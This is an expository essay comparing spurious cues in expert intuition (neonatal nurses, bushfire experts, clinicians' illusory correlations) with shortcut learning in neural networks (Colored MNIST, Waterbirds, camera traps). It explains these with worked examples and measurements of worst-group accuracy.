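# Spurious cues in expert intuition and in neural networks

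## What is a spurious cue, and how can experience teach one?

A spurious cue is a sign that pointed to the right answer where someone learned a task but does not point to it where they apply what they learned. Spurious cues can cause errors in both people and artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. Experienced recruiters and physicians often judge by intuition, in which a case's resemblance to earlier ones brings an answer to mind without deliberate reasoning. A neural network also sorts new cases using patterns in the examples it learned from. In both, reliance on a pattern that holds only in the old cases can look like knowledge of the task.

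Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have mostly worked on this problem apart, with separate vocabularies, so it helps to settle on one set of words.

### Cues and predictivity

A cue is any property of a case that a person or a network can use to judge it, such as a patient's temperature, a word in a sentence, or a patch of green in a photograph. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a "feature". People need cues to infer what they want to know but cannot observe, which psychologists call the criterion. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives tomorrow's temperature and an applicant's future college grades as examples of criteria.

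Predictivity is how often a cue points to the right answer in a given setting. Psychologists call it cue validity, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, calculated it for the quiz question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. One possible cue is whether a city has a football team in the top national league. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with a team was the larger in 87% of the pairs where only one city had one. The same cue might do better or worse among small towns or in another country, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein define validity only relative to a named group of cases.

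A cue's availability is how easily a given learner can extract and use it, regardless of how well it predicts. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term for networks in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* because predictivity alone could not explain which cues networks came to rely on.

### The learning setting and the target setting

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) argue in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* that people usually learn from one population of cases, the learning setting, and then have to judge cases from another, the target setting. The usual statistical account of learning from experience instead assumes that people learn from a sample and apply what they learn to more cases from the same population. In the paper's running example, a personnel manager who selects job candidates with a test has seen how earlier recruits with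 various scores performed and must now predict how new candidates will do. The two settings can relate in six ways.

In the simplest environment, past and future cases match exactly and the score predicts performance perfectly. On a graph of performance against score, past and future recruits all fall on one straight line. In the next environment, the match is exact except for chance. The points form a cloud around the line and the manager makes some mistakes, but the past cases don't mislead in any particular direction. Hogarth and colleagues call both environments kind.

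The remaining four are wicked, because the mismatch is systematic. In the first, the past lacks part of what the target setting contains. If the company never hired anyone who scored below 10, the manager doesn't know how low scorers would have performed. In the second, the past includes cases that the target setting lacks. If the local university lowers its admission standards, highly qualified graduates disappear from the applicant pool, but the manager, unaware of this, still reasons from a pool that included them. In the third, the settings overlap only in part, because something has altered the past cases. If everyone who scored above 10 received special treatment, such as an excellent mentor, and performed better for it, the manager wrongly credits the test for the improvement. In the fourth, the two settings share nothing, as when the manager judges candidates by physical appearance,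 which has no relation to performance.

These four do different kinds of damage. Where low scorers are missing, the test may still be a good cue, but the manager lacks evidence about part of its range. The mentored recruits show more directly how experience can teach a spurious cue. High scores do go with high performance in the manager's records. But part of that link depends on mentoring, though nothing in the records shows this, and the link will weaken for any candidate who does not get a mentor.

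Environments also vary in how kind they are, and prediction can still be hard in a kind one. Hogarth and colleagues point out that with enough random noise, a manager in a kind environment could predict worse than one in a wicked environment. More experience helps with chance errors, which average out over a larger sample, but it does not remove a systematic mismatch.

Hogarth's earlier definition, from 2001, called an environment wicked if feedback about outcomes was poor, misleading or missing, as it was for a physician whose typhoid forecasts came true because he spread the disease himself. The 2015 definition depends only on whether the setting where something is learned matches the setting where it is applied. It is more useful here because it also covers learners that get an accurate answer for every case they learn from, as neural networks usually do in training.

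People tend to assume a match unless they have evidence against it. Hogarth and colleagues offer several reasons. People often need only a rough indication of direction. It is unclear, even in principle, how to correct for cases one never saw. Correcting also requires a kind of reflection on one's own knowledge that people may not be capable of.

### How engineers train and test a network

To train a network to sort photographs, engineers collect examples and give each one a label with the right answer, such as "cat" or "dog". The network uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn each photograph into a guess. An algorithm repeatedly compares the guesses with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network comes to use the cues that reduce the error. Because a label gives the answer without the reason for it, a cue the engineers never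 thought of counts as much as the one they had in mind.

Before training, engineers usually set aside a random part of the examples as a test set. Because the split is random, the training and test examples come from the same source, and researchers call the test in-distribution. The test is useful because a network that has merely memorised its training examples will fail it.

But a random split also guarantees a kind environment in testing, whatever the network will meet later. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original samples came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that "shuffling the data is something that we do, not something that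 Nature does". Shuffling destroys the information about which cues stay reliable across groups of writers. An out-of-distribution test, which uses cases from a different source, may recover it.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. The paper reaches this definition by elimination. Only some possible rules fit the training examples, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same distribution. Of the rules that pass both tests, the intended rule still works on examples from a different distribution, while shortcuts fail.

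Their demonstration uses a small network and pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The trained network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location. At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test that kept the same layout and sizes could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

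Animals find shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that learned their way through a maze apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising, because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Closer investigation showed that the rats were smelling the paint. Each colour had its own odour, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the remarkable colour vision disappeared. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s and has no published experiment behind it, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. It does illustrate the point well. In the original maze, smell and colour led to the same choices, and a rat's score could not show which of them it was using. (Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, is the better-known relative of these rats.)

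Current AI systems still learn spurious cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an AI agent that could either search the web or run code. In training, factual questions, which usually called for a search, came with a particular formatting mark. When the researchers added the same mark to a mathematics question that called for code, the agent searched the web instead.

Hermann and colleagues note that machine-learning papers use "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. A cue is spurious relative to a learning setting and a target setting, whether or not anyone relies on it. A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a cue. The odour of the paint was a spurious cue for every rat, including those that didn't use it, and a rat that steered by it was taking a shortcut.

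### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common answers and two cues. The spurious cue is right in 95% of cases in the learning setting but in only 50% in the target setting, which is no better than chance. The other is a core cue, meaning that its link to the answer holds in both settings. It is right in 85% of cases in each.

| Rule | Accuracy in the learning setting | Accuracy in the target setting |
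|---|---|---|
| Follow the spurious cue | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the core cue | 85% | 85% |

On 1,000 test cases from the learning setting, the spurious cue gives 950 right answers and the core cue gives 850. On 1,000 cases from the target setting, the spurious cue gives 500 and the core cue gives 850. Anyone who uses the first test to choose between two networks, or two job applicants, where one relies on each cue, will choose the wrong one for the target setting. A larger test from the learning setting would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the spurious cue's 95% accuracy there.

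If the two cues make their errors independently, the most accurate rule that combines them in the learning setting gives the same answers as the spurious cue alone. The cues disagree in 185 of 1,000 cases, and the spurious cue is right in 77% of those, so the rule follows it whenever they disagree. When they agree, the rule gives their shared answer. A learner that ends up with this rule has interpreted its evidence correctly. In the target setting, however, the cues disagree in half of all cases, and the core cue is right in 85% of those.

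The failure can also go unnoticed for a while after the rule is put into use. If four out of five new cases resemble the old ones, the spurious cue is still slightly more accurate overall (86% against 85%), and all of its extra errors occur in the other fifth.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) provides theoretical support for the example. It proves that, for a class of regression models, there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious cue and in-distribution test error, so relying on the cue can lower that error.

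Arjovsky and colleagues built a version with real images, called Colored MNIST. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could give the right answer at most 75% of the time. Then they coloured every digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one part of the training data, 90% in the other part, and only 10% in the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0%. This test is harsher than the 95/50 example because colour indicated the wrong label nine times out of ten, whereas the cue in that example only became useless.

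Researchers still use this design. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a rule based on shape alone stayed near 85% accuracy both in training and outside it. When colour matched the label in 98% of the training cases, an ordinarily trained model approached 99% accuracy in training but fell to 14% outside it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the same kind of reversal to text classification.

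In all these experiments the researchers knew which cue would fail, because they had planted it. With found data, a test from a different source may not reveal the spurious cue. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models by their accuracy on five outside datasets and, separately, by how heavily they relied on five known shortcuts. For two of the five datasets, the accuracy ranking matched the shortcut ranking less well than the ranking from the ordinary in-distribution test did, partly because the outside datasets contained the same shortcuts as the training data. A second test exposes a spurious cue only if the cue predicts less well there than in the training data.

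### Three meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in this sense. It is also stable, so someone could predict the tides from the moonlight fairly well.

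Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we should not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

In another sense, a cue is spurious if the designer did not want the network to rely on it. Geirhos and colleagues contrast shortcuts with an "intended solution", and they concede that which solution is intended depends on who is judging. A cue can be spurious in this sense, too, without being unstable. If stars were larger than moons in every picture the network would ever have to sort, counting white pixels would never fail, even though the designer did not intend it.

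Machine-learning papers mix these meanings. Bell and Wang examined 287 of them and found that 44% objected to spurious correlations because they do not generalise, 36% appealed to relevance to the task, 28% to social harm and 18% to what a human would use, with some papers counted more than once. Only 4% relied on causality, the textbook definition. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) likewise find no agreed formal definition of a shortcut and propose their own, which is very broad. If some cue determines the answer perfectly, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut under their definition, so it cannot separate reliance on a spurious cue from ordinary error.

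From here on, a cue is "spurious" if it is unstable, meaning that its link to the outcome does not hold in the setting where the judgment is used. This definition works for both people and networks because it does not depend on an intended solution. Nobody designed a physician's intuition, so it has no intended solution to compare it with. Researchers can also apply the definition without settling what causes what, by comparing how well the cue predicts the outcome in the setting where it was learned and in the setting where the judgment is used.

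Calling a cue spurious therefore requires naming a target setting, and Bell and Wang complain that machine-learning researchers rarely do this. No cue holds in every conceivable setting, so without a named target any cue could count as spurious. For example, a cue learned from photographs taken in one city may hold in the next city but fail on another continent.

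## When do experts come to trust cues that fail elsewhere?

Experts learn bad cues by much the same process as good ones. Herbert Simon, who worked on both human thinking and early AI, wrote in 1992 that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this view, a nurse senses that an infant is gravely ill in the same way that a small child recognizes a dog, and neither has to be able to name the cue.

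Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such intuitions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how they go wrong. Gary Klein studied fire crew commanders, who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. A commander would usually think of one plausible action, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their views, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they endorsed Simon's definition and agreed on two conditions that an intuition must meet to count as skilled.

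One condition is that the environment offers valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could in principle identify and what happens next. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs, but a share price about to rise probably gives none that the public can see, because buyers would already have acted on them and pushed the price up. The other condition is that people have enough opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback. Chase and Simon estimated that chess masters need about 10,000 hours of practice, though most skills take far less.

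These conditions are sensible, but meeting them in one setting doesn't show that a cue will work in another. A cue can be valid on the ward where a nurse works, and the nurse can have years of good feedback on it, yet it can still fail on another ward. An expert who has met both conditions is in roughly the same position as a network that has passed an in-distribution test. Kahneman and Klein do allow for wicked environments, but whether an environment is wicked depends on where the expert will use what they learned there, so someone has to check both conditions again whenever the cases change.

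Experts can come to trust bad cues in two ways. Some cues were reliable where the expert learned them, while others were never reliable anywhere and the expert believes in them because they seem to fit.

### Cues that are valid only locally

Nurses in neonatal intensive care use some cues that are valid in newborns but can fail in adults. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. By questioning them closely about particular incidents, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

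Related work confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff, so the cues held in more than one neonatal unit. They would not hold on a ward of adults, where a few of them would indicate the opposite. A clinician used to adults might likewise mistake a sign of infection in a newborn for a sign of health. The case shows that a cue can be valid in one setting and fail in another, but it does not show that experts keep trusting the cue where it fails. Kahneman and Klein report no test of the nurses on adults, and a nurse who knows that the patient is an adult may well switch to other signs.

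Kahneman and Klein also give a different kind of example, in which people have had no opportunity to learn the rules. They contrast experienced fire commanders, who can often judge when a house is likely to collapse, with firefighters at a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding of the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. In Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer's terms, the firefighters' past experience lacks part of what the target setting contains.

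The skyscraper example would also involve a spurious cue if the commanders judged the danger by some sign, such as how long the fire had been burning, that predicts collapse well in buildings with intact shielding but badly in this one. That is plausible, but Kahneman and Klein do not identify any such sign. The commanders might equally have had no relevant intuition, or have had one and distrusted it. The example shows that experts can face situations their experience has not prepared them for, but it does not establish that the commanders relied on a cue that used to work.

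### The bushfire experts

A documented error comes from a different kind of firefighter, one who fights bush fires. The spread of a bush fire depends mainly on the wind and the slope of the ground. Fires tend to move with the wind and uphill. When the wind blows uphill, both push the fire the same way. When it blows downhill, they push in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on their relative strength. A strong wind will drive the fire down the slope, but against a light wind the fire may climb.

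In two experiments, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how fires would spread. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when wind and slope opposed each other. They tended to neglect the slope. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997), in *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, had already noted that expert firefighters sometimes underestimate the importance of terrain.

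In the second experiment, Lewandowsky and Kirsner described some fires to the experts as fires to be brought under control and others as back burns, which firefighters light in the path of a main fire to starve it of fuel. This description has no effect on the physics, and the wind and slope were the same in both cases. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000) report in *Competing Strategies in Categorization* that when a light wind blew downhill, the experts uniformly expected a fire that had to be controlled to spread with the wind, but expected an identical back burn to spread uphill, into the wind.

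The experts gave opposite answers about the fire's direction in two contexts that posed the same physical problem, and were right in only one of them. Some of them had more than 15 years of experience. Novices' predictions did not depend on the context, which suggests that the experts had picked up the habit on the job.

A commander who predicts a fire's direction from its type will usually be right without working out how wind and slope combine. Most fires that crews have to control cover ground that slopes in various directions, so wind drives them overall. Crews tend not to light back burns in strong wind, and they choose an ignition point from which the fire is likely to advance towards the main one, so slope matters more in these fires.

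This is the best example of a locally valid cue in the literature on experts considered here. The researchers identified the cue, changed it while holding everything else fixed, and saw the predictions reverse. In the previous section's terms, the experts were taking a shortcut. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the type of fire predicts direction in the field, which is inferred from how crews use back burns, not from a count of real fires.

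The example also shows that a cue can fail within experts' ordinary work. These experts were in the same country, with familiar kinds of vegetation, and their work includes controlling fires on slopes where a light wind blows downhill. Such fires are just uncommon enough that a rule can get them wrong and still have a good record.

The interplay of wind and slope does not seem too hard to learn. In the 1997 work, novices learned to use both variables if they first saw a diagram in which the fire spreads whichever way the flames lean relative to the ground. The commanders' training also strongly emphasized the physics of fire. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths think it more likely that an early, convenient rule got in the way of learning a better one. In their experiments with a simplified version of the task, people who saw the diagram at the outset adopted the better strategy, while people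 who had already learned the convenient rule did not switch when they saw the diagram.

### Cues that were never valid

The bushfire experts' cue had earned some trust. Other professionals have relied on cues with no such record.

In the 1960s many clinical psychologists used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws human figures and the clinician reads personality traits or symptoms from them. Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians what different features of the drawings meant. Ninety-one per cent said that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence (summarised in Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015, *Illusory Correlation*). Many earlier studies had found no such relationships.

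The Chapmans then gave drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two symptoms of the person who had supposedly made it, such as being suspicious of other people or worrying about how manly he was. The Chapmans had assigned the symptoms at random, and each symptom appeared once with each drawing, so nothing in the drawings could predict the symptoms. When the students reported which features had gone with which symptoms, they named the same pairs as the clinicians. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation, meaning that people report a relationship that is absent from the cases they saw, weaker than they say, or the reverse of what they say.

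Their 1969 study used the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in a series of inkblots. Psychiatrists then still classed homosexuality as a disorder, and clinicians looked for signs of it in the answers. When the Chapmans asked clinicians which signs they saw, an overwhelming majority named answers that mentioned things such as feminine clothing or genitals. The Chapmans again showed students a set of answers paired with statements about the patients, arranged so that these signs had zero correlation with homosexuality. The students reported the same signs as the clinicians.

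The students and the clinicians shared the same associations between ideas. Suspicion brings eyes to mind, and intelligence brings heads to mind, even for people who have never looked at a patient. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, measured associations of this kind directly. Graphologists claim to read personality from handwriting, and employers, especially in France, have used them to select staff. The evidence for graphology is poor. A review of more than 200 studies put the correlation between handwriting and personality at about 0.12 when all the writers copied the same text, and even that figure may be inflated. A correlation of that size is too weak for an ordinary observer to notice.

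In King and Koehler's first experiment, 78 psychology students studied a book of 40 cases for 15 minutes. Each case contained a recipe copied out by hand and a personality profile said to be the writer's. The researchers had made up the profiles and paired them with the handwriting at random. They also made a second version with every personality score reversed, so that any chance relationship in one version ran the opposite way in the other. The students then made 84 judgments about how features of handwriting, such as size or speed, went with traits such as modesty or caution. A separate group of 80 students, who did not know the study involved handwriting analysis, rated how similar the words were in meaning, for example "fast" and "impulsive".

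The students' judgments from the two versions had a correlation of 0.83, though they should have been unrelated or opposed if the students had gone by the cases. The actual statistics of the cases explained at most about 2% of the variation in the judgments, and similarity in meaning explained a further 39% in one version and 44% in the other. King and Koehler had taken six pairs of handwriting and personality dimensions from graphologists' claims, and the students perceived the claimed link in all six. They associated large writing with egotism, and writing that climbed across the page with optimism.

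Someone who saw no pattern but faced 84 questions might have felt obliged to report one, and guessed from the words. King and Koehler therefore ran a second experiment, with 58 students, in which they built correlations of 0.95 or more into four of the pairs. In each version of the book, two of these correlations agreed with the graphologists and two contradicted them, for instance by pairing large writing with modesty.

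| Feature of handwriting | Mean judgment when the cases agreed with graphologists | Mean judgment when the cases contradicted them |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.03 | 0.45 |
| Compact | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| Ascending | 0.93 | −0.17 |
| Fast | 2.14 | −1.55 |

*Judgments ran from −4 to 4. A positive number means that the students reported the relationship that was really in the cases, as King and Koehler scored it.*

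The students mostly missed an almost perfect relationship when it contradicted the meaning of the words. They did even worse with speed, reporting that fast writers were impulsive in cases where fast writers were almost always cautious. Speed and impulsiveness were the pair most strongly associated in meaning, and speed was also among the handwriting features that independent raters agreed on least, which made it easier for the students to see what they expected. The guessing objection doesn't explain these results well, since the students had real relationships to report.

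These spurious cues did not work in any setting, unlike cues that are valid in one setting but fail in others. The clinicians credited their experience, but they had not learned the cues from it. This matters for any comparison with neural networks, which start without a clinician's ideas about eyes and suspicion. The star-and-moon network in the previous section went wrong by relying on a relationship between shape and location that really did exist in its training examples.

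The participants in the handwriting experiments and those who saw the rigged drawings and inkblots were all students. The results bear on experts because the students' beliefs matched those that practitioners already held. This makes it likely that practitioners got their beliefs the same way, but they could also have learned them from manuals, which list the same signs, and later seen them confirmed. Either way, training offers little protection. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham, who paired the scales of a standard personality questionnaire with statements about behaviour so that no scale appeared with any one statement more often than with another. Undergraduates saw a relationship for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine.

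Something similar seems to happen in professions with better feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who had ample chance to learn which players succeed but still gave too much weight to whether a young man looked like a ballplayer. But that evidence comes from a journalist's book, and looks may once have had some predictive value.

### Experts without their familiar patterns

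Removing a cue is a cleaner way to test whether experts rely on it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the classic demonstration, in which Chase and Simon briefly showed players a chessboard and asked them to recall it. Masters did far better than novices when the position could occur in a real game, but lost this advantage when the pieces stood at random. They had been recognising arrangements that games tend to produce, few of which appear on a random board, rather than relying on a better memory in general.

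Masters also do worse on real positions from parts of the game they know less well. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* reports that expert players working within their specialisation remembered positions and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. They also considered fewer lines of play, and followed each one further, than they did outside their specialisation.

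How well doctors diagnose can depend on how the cues are presented. Larrick and Feiler report a 2004 experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman on the diagnosis of skin conditions. Some doctors saw a photograph, some read an accurate list of everything visible in it, and some read the list and then saw the photograph. Trainees diagnosed more accurately if they read the list first, presumably because it drew their attention to signs they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when the photograph followed. Only some of the listed signs mattered to the diagnosis, and the experienced doctors apparently had a routine for spotting those and ignoring the rest.

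Most of these results show that expert recognition is narrow, not that experts rely on spurious cues. A random chessboard removes the master's familiar patterns without making them misleading, and the master falls to the level of a novice but not below it. The specialists were still strong players outside their specialty. The dermatology result comes closest, because the experts did worse with the extra information than they would have done without it, but they did worse because it disrupted a good routine. To show that an expert trusts a cue that fails, a study has to leave the cue in place and break its link with the outcome, as the bushfire experiment did.

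### Fractionated expertise

The same person can therefore be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they regard it as the rule. They started from a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experienced members perform well. He listed chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges among those who do, and stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors among those who don't. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

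Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain well but hail less well. Larrick and Feiler note that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* applies the idea that an expert's skill varies by task to sports clubs, where the same people may choose match tactics, set a conditioning programme and plan an injured player's recovery. These decisions feel alike and happen in the same rooms, but past experience may be a much better guide to some than to others.

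Fractionation explains how a competent person can come to use a spurious cue, but doing one task badly does not by itself imply that they use one. A forecaster may predict hail badly simply for lack of good cues. Financial analysts can learn to judge what a company is worth from many usable cues, such as its earnings and its competition. Changes in the share price, however, are close to unpredictable, because the price already reflects what analysts know. An analyst who recommends a share because the company is strong is applying a cue that is valid for one question to another. This is similar to a cue failing in a new setting, but it is not an example of that, because the companies are the same.

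The bushfire results suggest that the divisions can be even finer, occurring within what looks like the single task of predicting where a fire will go. Lewandowsky and Kirsner conclude that expertise may consist of separate pieces of knowledge, some of which contradict each other. Whenever a fire was a back burn, their experts said it could climb against a light wind, but they did not apply that knowledge to the other kind of fire.

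### Do experts notice when their cues stop working?

Cues that fail elsewhere would not matter much if experts could tell when a situation was unfamiliar, and Klein thinks that good experts often can. He considers it a mark of real expertise to recognise that a situation is abnormal and calls for something new. Some physicians sense that a case fits no familiar category and deliberately search for a diagnosis. Klein also points to weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. They use standard methods, get clear feedback and face direct consequences when they are wrong.

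Kahneman describes other professionals, such as psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but very little on long-term ones. The confidence they have earned on the short-term judgments carries over to the long-term ones. People can't tell from the experience of an intuition whether it comes from skill, because a mistaken one comes to mind just as quickly and can feel just as certain.

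Kahneman and Klein offer a way to reconcile the two positions. An expert notices an anomaly by detecting something odd in the world, but noticing that an intuition is unsound requires detecting something odd about where it came from, which people are poor at. Kahneman and Klein both accept that subjective confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is sound.

Kahneman and Klein cite two books by doctors about medical thinking as evidence for physicians' sense of the abnormal. The books describe this ability vividly but do not measure how often it fails. The evidence from chess is somewhat firmer, because specialists searched more widely when a position was unfamiliar. An expert's approach can evidently adjust to unfamiliar material, whether or not the expert is aware of it.

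A spurious cue misleads experts in cases that look normal. A fire commander may well slow down at a burning skyscraper because it is plainly unlike a burning house. The bushfire experts had no comparable warning. They were looking at an ordinary fire on an ordinary slope, knew both the wind and the gradient, and agreed about where the fire would go.

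## What have networks learned from backgrounds and wording instead of the task?

The bushfire experts relied on the type of fire, which usually agreed with the physics. Image classifiers, the networks that name what a photograph shows, have similarly relied on scenery. Gulls tend to be near water, so the background of a photograph is a fair guide to the bird in it. Language networks have relied on particular words. The best-known demonstrations date from 2018 to 2020 and used networks that are now obsolete, but some of the same failures have occurred in later networks.

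### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gathered images from twenty camera traps, trained networks on images from a few locations and tested the networks on images from other locations. The networks did poorly at the new locations, especially at naming the animal rather than just finding it.

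A fixed camera photographs the same rocks and bushes every time. If coyotes pass one camera far more often than the rest, its rocks become a cue for coyotes. But lighting also differs between locations, and a new region brings new species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, described accuracy falling "catastrophically" in a new region and attributed the drop to unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. So camera traps show that networks fail in new places, but not how much of the failure comes from the background. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same images, from the American Southwest, and others from the Serengeti to develop a model that copes with a change of region.

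### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To isolate the background, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made their own pictures. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, either an ocean or lake, or a forest. The network had to say whether each bird was a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of each type appeared on its usual background. *ExMap* (2024) gives the number of images in each group:

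| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 (100%) | 184 (0%) |
| Waterbirds | 56 (0%) | 1,057 (100%) |

*Training images in each group. The percentages are the accuracy of an imaginary rule that looks only at the background.*

The imaginary rule classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95%, although it uses no information about the bird itself and gets every waterbird on land wrong. Sagawa and colleagues therefore reported worst-group accuracy as well as the average. They divided the test images into groups by type of bird and background, measured accuracy in each group, and took the lowest figure, which is 0% for the imaginary rule.

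A real network did better than that. Sagawa and colleagues took a network pretrained on general photographs and trained it on their Waterbirds dataset until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. They weighted the average by each group's share of the training data, so it is the accuracy an ordinary in-distribution test would have found. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average, so a network could get all of them wrong and still score almost 99%.

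Accuracy on the training images didn't reveal the problem either, because the network classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly. It had probably memorised many of them. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the images, the network got only 7.1% of its worst group right in training and 6.7% in testing, although its average test accuracy was 93.8%. These scores are close to what the imaginary rule would get, which suggests that the network learned the background first and the exceptions later.

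The 60% figure probably makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, so a network that correctly classified one of them as a landbird would be counted as wrong.

The background may not be a spurious cue at all. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how someone collected the data. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, so taking the water into account helps when sorting ordinary photographs of lakes. By contrast, a photographer's signature that appeared only on pictures of waterbirds would be an accident of collection. Under the definition used here, the background is spurious only if the network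 also has to work where birds turn up in unusual places. Worst-group accuracy estimates how well the network would do if all the birds were in unusual places.

Researchers now also measure worst-group performance on data other than bird photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. It scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that an ordinarily trained network scored 80.0% on average and 72.1% in its worst group on a set of intensive-care records, with groups defined by race and gender.

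A network may score low in one group because it saw too few such cases in training, so a low score does not prove that it used a spurious cue. Researchers can also measure scores only for groups they have thought of. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that the groups that matter may become known only after a system is in use.

### How much weight does the background get?

People also use backgrounds to recognize objects. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then very briefly showed them an object. They identified a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing the kitchen than after seeing no scene. They did worse with objects that didn't belong in the scene, and worst when the object, such as a loaf-shaped mailbox, looked like one that did.

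Using the background is sensible when the object is hard to see, as it was in Palmer's experiment. A person who gets a good look at a mailbox in a kitchen will presumably recognize it. The important question is how much weight the background gets when the object is in plain view.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues studied the role of backgrounds in ordinary object photographs. The most detailed recent measurements come from *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), in which Bersch, Tran and Roig tested 35 image models. They removed the object from each of 1,137 photographs, filled in the hole, and pasted in other objects, ranging from ones closely related to the original to ones quite unlike it.

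The models relied mainly on the object. When it stood alone on a plain background, accuracy was only about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. But the models also used the background. When the object was missing, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time, from about a thousand possible categories. In the mixed pictures, every model became less accurate as the new object became less like the original, with a drop of between 9 and 19 points from the most similar objects to the least similar.

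Bersch and colleagues measured similarity by how image classifiers arrange their categories. The steady decline in accuracy did not appear when they used a hierarchy of word meanings instead, so the result does not apply to every sense in which an object can be out of place. On some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less similar. Comparing these models with people would require showing both the same pictures for the same time.

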